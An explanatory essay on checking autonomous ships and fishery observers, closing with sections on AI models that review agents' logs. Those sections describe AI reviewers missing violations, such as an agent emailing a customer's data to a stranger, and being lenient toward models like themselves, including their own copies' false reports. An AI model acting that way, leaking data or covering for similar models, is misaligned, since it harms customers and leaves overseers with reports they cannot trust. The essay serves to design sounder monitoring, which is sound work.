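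### Turning "give way" into a test

Autonomous ships must follow the same collision regulations as other ships. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the main rules. When two vessels cross, the vessel that has the other on its right must take early, substantial action to keep clear, for example by turning right. The other vessel normally holds its course and speed. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn right. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the vessel it is passing.

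A mariner can judge what "early" means, but a computer needs a number, and the regulations don't give one. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, turn the description of a crossing into conditions that software can check. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds time limits for the response. Together, the two papers give a five-part test.

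1. The other vessel lies between 10° and 112.5° to the right of the bow. Within 10° of the bow on either side, the encounter may be head-on.
2. The two headings differ by between 10° and 170°, so the vessels are crossing and not following or meeting each other.
3. The vessels are close enough, given their relative speed, to pose a risk of collision within a set time.
4. These conditions last for a set period, so that a brief radar error doesn't trigger the rule.
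5. The vessel manoeuvres within a time limit, *t*, and the risk of collision is gone within 2*t*.

The time limits have to suit the vessel. Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on model boats 1 and 2.6 metres long and checked whether the conditions would hold between 1 and 2.5 seconds ahead. For a cargo ship, the check would have to look minutes ahead.

Dietrich and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about where the other vessel will be. They calculate a best and a worst score for each condition over all the positions that vessel could plausibly reach. The condition holds if both scores are positive and fails if both are negative. If the signs differ, there isn't enough information to decide. An inspector could use the same three outcomes when a radar track is imprecise.

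Some encounters still need a person's judgement. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) notes that avoiding a collision takes precedence over strictly following the encounter rules. A ship that the rules required to hold its course may therefore have been right to turn. The rules also cover only pairs of vessels. With three, a ship might have to hold its course for one and turn for another, and an automatic scoring system could mark either choice as a violation.

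### What simulated encounters can show

*A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 encounters common in collision-avoidance research and measures how close the vessels pass and their errors in speed and heading. Adding rain, fog and waves substantially affected the simulated ship's performance. In the model, radar's error in measuring distance doubles when the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter of its former value. A system that passes its tests in clear weather may therefore fail in heavy rain.

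A standard set of 22 encounters makes it possible to compare systems, but developers know the encounters in advance and can tune their software to them. Larger sets make such tuning harder.

A larger set of scenarios also gives a more precise failure rate. Suppose a system collides in 12 of 400 simulated scenarios, or 3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, so a second system that collides in 4 per cent of 400 scenarios isn't clearly worse.

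The 3 per cent is also not an accident rate, because test scenarios put ships in danger far more often than an ordinary voyage does. Suppose only one real encounter in 1,000 were as difficult as the simulated ones and the rest were harmless. Software that collides in 3 per cent of the difficult encounters would collide in 3 of every 100,000 encounters overall. To estimate the failure rate at sea from a simulated one, an inspector needs to know how often each kind of encounter happens there.

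Other researchers search for failures. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) describes how researchers created 6,000 scenarios for a collision-avoidance system, using a neural network to select difficult situations. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, go further and train simulated ships to cause collisions by choosing new waypoints as they sail. Training penalises the ships more the further they miss their target, and also penalises unrealistically abrupt turns.

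This search needs no access to the navigation software's code. A manufacturer can supply a sealed copy that accepts inputs and returns steering commands, so an inspector could test it without learning trade secrets. The trained ships also worked against a different version of the collision-avoidance software, which suggests that an inspector could reuse them after an update.

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from strict verification, which would prove the system safe under every possible condition. A search can find a dangerous failure, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. Each collision also needs a closer look, since a ship trained to hit another may have left the other ship no way to escape.

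### Evidence from a real voyage

Once a ship is in service, an inspector can draw on several records of what it did.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tests and sea trials | Operator, under a plan approved by the flag state | How one software version behaved in chosen conditions | Other conditions and later versions may differ |
| Voyage data recorder | Operator | The ship's movements and sensor readings | A faulty sensor produces a faulty record |
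| Remote-centre log | Operator or a contractor | Commands, alerts and who was in control | It may miss events while the connection was down |
| Position broadcast | Operator | Where the ship reported being | The reported position may be false |
| Shore or satellite radar | A coastal authority or satellite company | Where a vessel was | It doesn't show why the vessel acted |
| Another ship's recorder | That ship's operator | How the encounter looked from the other side | That operator may also be at fault |

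A voyage data recorder is a ship's version of an aircraft's black box. On a crewed ship, its recordings include voices on the bridge, which help investigators understand what the officers were thinking. On an uncrewed ship, investigators need a record of the software's inputs and decisions instead. The code applies the existing recorder rules to every autonomous ship and recommends that logs be detailed enough to reconstruct operations, including automated decisions. If operators follow it, investigators could have a fuller record of an uncrewed ship's decisions than of a human officer's.

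The code says remote centres should keep their data in tamper-proof storage, but the operator or its contractor still runs the system that writes the data. The minimum storage period is only 30 days, so if a satellite company supplies a suspicious track six weeks after a voyage, the operator may already have deleted the matching logs. Flag states and marine investigators can request the data, but the code gives no such right to a coastal state's fisheries agency. It also doesn't provide for routinely comparing the data with a track from an outside source.

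Several of these records can agree because they share a source. A ship's satellite receiver may feed its recorder, its position broadcast and the display at the remote centre. If the receiver is wrong, all three will show the same false position, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Records that share a receiver therefore count as a single self-report.

From 2028, ships may use a newer broadcast system, VDES, in place of the Automatic Identification System. VDES can use digital signatures to confirm who sent a message, which will make it harder to impersonate another ship. But a ship could still sign and send a false report of its own position.

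### Comparing a logged track with radar

Suppose that at 12:00 an uncrewed cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles north and 4 nautical miles east of it, heading west at the same speed. Both would reach the same point at 12:20. The uncrewed ship must give way because the other ship is 45° to the right of its bow.

The inspector has set limits in advance that require the ship to turn within 5 minutes and, within 10 minutes, be on a course that will keep it at least 1 mile from the other ship. According to its log, it turned 40° to the right at 12:04. A shore radar with an error of up to 0.1 miles shows the same turn at 12:09.

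To find how close the ships will pass, let (*x*, *y*) be the other ship's position relative to the uncrewed one, in miles east and north. Let (*u*, *v*) be its relative velocity in miles per minute. If both ships hold their course and speed,

closest distance = |*xv* − *yu*| / √(*u*² + *v*²)

After the turn, the relative velocity is (−0.329, −0.153). If the ship turns at 12:04, when the other ship is 3.2 miles east and 3.2 miles north, the closest distance is 1.5 miles, but this falls to 1.1 miles if it turns at 12:09, when the other ship is 2.2 miles away in each direction. This calculation leaves out the short time the ship takes to turn.

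| Check | Ship's log | Shore radar |
|---|---|---|
| Start of turn | 12:04 | 12:09 |
| Turned within 5 minutes | Pass | Fail |
| Closest distance | 1.5 miles | 1.1 miles |
| On a safe course within 10 minutes | Pass | Pass |

The ship acted four minutes too late, but its log doesn't show this. An inspector who looked only at the passing distance would have found nothing wrong.

Before accusing anyone, the inspector should rule out simpler explanations. A clock that was five minutes wrong would put the two tracks a mile apart before the turn, because the ship covers a mile in that time. If the tracks match until 12:04, the clock is fine, and the radar was probably following the right ship. By 12:09 the tracks are 0.7 miles apart, far more than the radar's error. Satellite interference could explain the gap, but it would be a coincidence for it to begin just as the software ordered a turn.

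The steering may have responded late and the log stored the planned track instead of the measured one, or somebody may have edited the log afterwards. Rudder readings from the uncrewed ship's recorder could help distinguish these explanations. The other ship's recorder is a more independent source, and its radar picture may show when the uncrewed ship turned.

Checking the decision is harder than checking the movement. The inspector could run a sealed copy of the approved software on the recorded sensor data and see whether it orders a turn at 12:04. If it doesn't, the data, the log or the software version is wrong. A match makes the logged decision more credible, but only if the sensor data are genuine.

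Regulators can't do this for every encounter, so they could follow the same order as British Columbia's logbook audits. The operator would submit its logs first, and the regulator would then choose random periods to compare with outside tracks. The operator shouldn't know in advance where the regulator has radar coverage. A single satellite image is a weaker check, since one taken at 12:03 would have matched the log.

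### If the vessel is fishing

Independent tracking could show that an uncrewed trawler entered a closed area, but not what was in its net. Inspectors could weigh the landed fish in port as usual. For fish discarded at sea, they would have only data from the operator's cameras and sensors, with no observer's records to compare it with.

In the Alaska pollock trial, cameras checked that crews kept their salmon aboard for counting ashore. A regulator could apply the same approach to an uncrewed vessel by requiring it to land everything it catches, including fish it can't sell. Cameras would then only have to show whether the vessel discarded anything, which is much easier than identifying and weighing every discarded fish. To make the footage independent evidence, the regulator would need to seal the cameras and receive the recordings directly rather than through the operator's remote centre.

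## Keeping observers, reviewers and automated monitors reliable

Even when a regulator receives untampered footage, somebody has to notice what it shows. Observers, video reviewers and AI models that read logs all miss things, and some face pressure to ignore violations. If the regulator doesn't know how often violations go unreported, it will mistake a lack of reports for good behaviour.

### Animals that observers miss because of their instructions

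Observers on gillnet vessels off the north-eastern United States follow one of two protocols. On fish-focused trips they record kept and discarded fish, and they are often still working through one haul when the next net comes up. On mammal-focused trips they must watch the net as the crew hauls it in. Both protocols require them to record every marine mammal they see, but some animals drop out of the net before it reaches the deck, and an observer who is measuring fish can easily miss them.

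Precoda and Orphanides (2024), in *Impact of fishery observer protocol on estimated bycatch rates of marine mammals*, paired each trip under one protocol with a trip under the other that was similar in date, location and gear. The table covers live and freshly dead animals. The last column gives the estimated number of unseen animals on fish-focused trips in 2019, as a percentage of the number recorded.

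| Species | Recorded as falling out, fish-focused | Recorded as falling out, mammal-focused | Addition to the 2019 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey seal | 12 of 244 (5%) | 26 of 253 (10%) | 3% |
| Harbour seal | 1 of 70 (1%) | 16 of 159 (10%) | 6% |
| Harbour porpoise | 11 of 78 (14%) | 21 of 84 (25%) | 25% |

The estimate for porpoises works like this. Over the years, mammal-focused observers had recorded 51 porpoises falling out and 130 that the crew removed from the net. Fish-focused observers in 2019 recorded 17 removed and 2 falling out. If porpoises fell out equally often on both kinds of trip, the number that fell on the fish-focused trips was about

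17 × 51 / 130 ≈ 6.7

Observers therefore missed about 4.7 porpoises, which is 25 per cent of the 19 they recorded, or 20 per cent of the true total. The estimate is rough because there were so few animals, and for porpoises the difference between the protocols could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

The seal figures are probably too low. The method assumes that fish-focused observers saw every animal the crew removed by hand, but they also recorded these seals at a lower rate than mammal-focused observers did. For harbour seals, the rates were 0.11 and 0.18 per million square-foot hours of netting, respectively. Observers under both protocols don't count animals that fall out of the net underwater.

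One remedy is to pick some hauls at random on each trip and have the observer do nothing but watch the net during them, though this leaves fewer fish records. Similarly, an AI reviewer told to look for deleted files may pass a log in which the agent emailed a customer's data to a stranger, so an operator should also test its reviewer on violations that the instructions don't mention.

### Pressure from the people being watched

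An observer lives and works among the crew and depends on them in an emergency. US law forbids anyone to assault, intimidate, bribe or interfere with an observer. In *Harassment and obstruction of observers in U.S. fisheries*, Dobson, Kahley and colleagues (2023) classified 10,346 citations for suspected violations in Alaska and the Northeast from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 1,675 (16 per cent) concerned observers. Some crews had tampered with an observer's samples or sorted the catch while the observer was elsewhere. Fines followed 8 per cent of observer-related violations, compared with 76 per cent of violations for exceeding a catch limit.

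Official figures leave out many of the incidents. Jeroue, Faunce and colleagues (2025), in *Estimates of disclosure and victimization rates for fishery observers*, used anonymous surveys in Alaska to find out how many harassed observers had reported it. About 45 per cent had done so in a given year, with rates of 57 per cent for assault and 18 per cent for sexual harassment. To estimate the total number of victims, the researchers divided the number of observers who filed official statements by the disclosure rate. If 50 observers filed statements, for example, the estimate would be 50 / 0.45, or about 111 victims. On this basis, 22 to 38 per cent of observers were victims each year from 2016 to 2022.

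Sometimes the people being watched keep the observer away. *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese whaling records, quotes a former supervisor of US observers, who said that whalers sent his two observers to the wrong landing station, hundreds of miles away, and lied about when catches would arrive. He said the observers were lucky to see half of the landings in a season.

Pay is a less obvious source of pressure on observers. On the US West Coast, the government at first paid for observers, but NMFS's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2019) records that this funding ended in September 2015 and the industry took over the full cost. Vessel owners also have to find the observers. PEER, a US advocacy group, says many companies that employ observers have ties to the fishing fleet. Such ties give an employer a reason to prefer observers skippers like, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed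 a record.

### Twenty-one years of violation reports in Alaska

Observers in Alaska also have to report suspected violations. *Fisheries observers as enforcement assets* (Faunce, Smith and colleagues, 2023) analysed 20,806 of their statements, made between 1999 and 2020. The yearly number ranged from 166 in 2001 to 2,203 in 2016. The paper also gives the number of incidents reported per 1,000 days at sea, to allow for changes in fishing and coverage.

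Much of the change in the figures came from the monitoring system. When new salmon rules took effect in 2011, statements about the catch-sharing programmes rose from 67 to 212 in a year, although salmon bycatch was low at the time. After a fire and explosion on the *Galaxy* killed three crew members in 2002, the programme replaced a vague category for safety problems with four specific ones, and reports of safety problems rose sharply. Individual staff also affected the figures, such as the enforcement agents who trained observers and helped them document harassment. Even a single hazard could distort the figures, as in 2005, when the rate for one type of safety incident jumped because an observer kept tripping over the same hose.

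Some increases did reflect what crews were doing. In 2015 a group of trawlers reached its salmon limit and had to stop fishing for the year. In 2016 observers reported a spike in crews' attempts to avoid salmon counts, including by denying observers access to the fish.

The outcomes of enforcement cases changed as well. Faunce and colleagues compared their recent cases with those in an earlier study.

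| Outcome | 2001–2006 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 324 (36.1%) | 199 (7.4%) |
| Prosecution declined | 381 (42.5%) | 1,592 (59.4%) |
| Dismissed | 119 (13.3%) | 782 (29.2%) |
| Unknown | 73 (8.1%) | 109 (4.1%) |
| Total | 897 | 2,682 |

(The paper prints the last total as 2,862, but its rows add up to 2,682, which also fits the percentages.)

The number of cases tripled while the number of penalties fell by more than a third. Faunce and colleagues think the main reason is volume. More than 400 regulations now apply, trainers tell observers to report when in doubt, and the enforcement office doesn't have enough staff to pursue everything. The fall in penalties therefore doesn't show that observers became less accurate, but it may discourage them, since a common reason for not reporting harassment is the belief that nothing will happen.

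An operator could see the same pattern with an AI reviewer. If the operator adds ten rules and tells the reviewer to flag anything doubtful, flags will rise even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed. The operator should record the date of every change to the reviewer's instructions, and run the old and new versions on the same logs before comparing one month's flags with the next.

### A fishery where pressure left little trace

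Pressure on observers doesn't always distort their records. In British Columbia's offshore trawl fishery, observers monitor more than 98 per cent of tows. Skippers would gain if observers under-reported discards, because marketable sablefish and dead halibut thrown back count against their quotas. Grinnell (2010), in *Evaluating the reliability and equitability of at-sea observer release reports*, predicted these discards from details such as depth, month and size of catch, then looked for observers whose reports were consistently higher or lower than predicted.

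About 10 per cent of observers would look unusual on this test by chance alone. The actual figures were 3.1 per cent for sablefish and 14.5 per cent for halibut. In total, observers may have under-reported dead halibut by about 2 tonnes out of 1,051, and even that could be due to chance.

The test compares each observer with the average one, so it cannot detect an error they all share. If every observer under-reported by a tenth, nobody would stand out. Two other findings leave some doubt. About 44 per cent of observers had never reported discarding any marketable sablefish. After allowing for other factors, observers with fewer than 27 days at sea classed about 12.5 per cent of the discarded sablefish as marketable, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for those with at least 54 days.

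Grinnell offers three explanations. Beginners may overestimate small amounts, experienced observers may have learned to avoid trouble with skippers, or they may have become better at persuading crews to keep marketable fish. Only the last is harmless, and we can't tell from the data which is right. I think this is good evidence against the idea that a few observers are corrupt, but weak evidence against the idea that all of them share a habit.

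### Rotation, payment and second looks

Rotating observers between vessels is meant to stop them from becoming too friendly with a skipper. Grinnell's data give only weak support for this concern. The share of halibut that observers reported as dead fell from 31.2 per cent on their first tow with a skipper to 29.8 per cent after 25 tows together, but then rose to 33.7 per cent after 390. If familiarity made observers more lenient, the share should have kept falling. Rotation also adds travel time and means observers know each vessel less well, and a programme that rotates people out of the job will have more beginners.

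When skippers choose and pay the company that supplies their observers, they can switch to one with less strict observers. Paying through a third party prevents this. In Alaska, the government contracts the observers for vessels with partial coverage and pays for them from a fee on landed fish. The drawback is that coverage then depends on how much the fee raises.

In double review, two people watch the same footage separately. In *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program* (Stahl and Carnes, 2020), three former observers reviewed footage of the same 30 hauls at eight times normal speed. Their counts of kept fish closely matched those of the onboard observers. For discards, the onboard observers' counts averaged 1.10 to 1.51 times the reviewers', depending on the reviewer.

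Two reviews can also give an estimate of what both reviewers missed:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose there are 100 violations and each reviewer finds 80. If their mistakes are independent, about 64 violations will be found by both, and the formula gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. But if both find the same 80, the formula gives 80, leaving out the other 20. The method is also slow. A reviewer in Hawaii working at four times normal speed could finish about ten hauls a week, so a second review of 30 hauls would take about three weeks.

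Testing reviewers on planted cases doesn't require their mistakes to be independent, because the answers are already known. Stahl and Carnes did something similar when they chose trips on which observers had recorded protected species and didn't tell the reviewers. The reviewers found 18 different turtles, but a turtle, a marine mammal and an albatross that were visible in the footage were each missed by at least one reviewer. Three more albatrosses never appeared on camera, so only a better camera position would have helped reviewers find them. Somebody has to collect or make realistic planted cases, though, and easy ones will make reviewers look better than they are.

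The last safeguard is to re-check a random sample of the work a reviewer has passed. On the US West Coast, contractors review the footage and the government re-checks their work. NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Electronic Monitoring Program Manual* (2024) allows for heavier checks on new reviewers and lighter ones as they meet the standards. Under the manual, the first reviewer also doesn't see the skipper's discard figures, which could bias the review. Government staff verify the contractor's notes instead of reviewing the footage from scratch. This is cheaper, but someone who sees the notes may overlook the same fish as the first reviewer, so at least part of the re-check should be done without them.

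### When AI models do the reviewing

Operators often use AI models to review logs because people can't read thousands of them. These models' error rates vary with the task. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the model that judged difficult claims missed 59 per cent of the unsupported ones. In Tang and colleagues' study, the model that identified developers' complaints raised few false alarms, but that doesn't show how many complaints it missed.

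An AI reviewer may also be lenient towards models like itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models by how much their mistakes overlapped. AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favoured models trained on text generated by the judge or a closely related model.

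Using another company's model as the second reviewer reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. Two AI reviewers may therefore agree because they both miss the same things, and the double-review formula will then underestimate the total.

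These three papers tested question answering and writing tasks, mostly with models that have since been replaced, so an operator should measure leniency on its own logs. Suppose model A misses 30 per cent of planted false reports from its own copies and 18 per cent of those from model B. The 12-point gap may reflect leniency, or A's false reports may be harder to spot. If human reviewers miss 22 per cent of A's and 18 per cent of B's, difficulty explains about 4 of the 12 points, and the other 8 are probably due to leniency.

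An operator can influence an AI reviewer even though the reviewer has no salary or career to protect, because the operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it if it flags too much. A skipper who could pick the observer would have similar power. The operator should therefore keep the planted-case results for every reviewer it tried, including those it rejected.

### Correcting a violation rate for missed cases

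Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen action logs and flags 80. People check the flags and confirm 60 violations, an observed rate of 6 per cent. The operator had also mixed in 100 extra logs with planted violations, and the reviewer caught 75 of them. Its miss rate is therefore 25 per cent, and

corrected rate = confirmed rate / (1 − miss rate) = 6% / 0.75 = 8%

Jeroue and colleagues used the same calculation for harassment. Here it gives an estimate of about 20 missed violations among the 920 logs that the reviewer passed. Allowing for chance in both samples, the true rate is probably between about 6 and 10 per cent.

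The correction assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If so, people who re-check a random 200 of the 920 passed logs should find about four violations. Finding 12 would suggest that the reviewer missed about 55 violations among the 920, which brings the total to 115 and the violation rate to 11.5 per cent. The reviewer's miss rate would then be about 48 per cent, and the operator should use the higher figures and plant harder cases next time. If the people re-checking the logs also miss some violations, the true violation rate is above 11.5 per cent.

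### Who appoints and pays outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

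Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports that a plant met the pollution limit fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most.

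AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund. A public body could assign the auditors for fixed terms and receive their reports at the same time as the company. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people can audit a leading AI developer and some of them will have worked for one or hope to. The public body could exclude auditors with recent ties and assign the rest at random.

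If companies keep the right to choose their own auditors, other limits would still help. West Coast vessel owners pay for their observers, but the government trains and certifies them. A public body could certify AI auditors too, and require a company to explain publicly why it dismissed one. It could also re-check a random sample of each auditor's work. Auditors could be asked which AI models they used, since relying on a company's own model to read its logs may make the audit too lenient.
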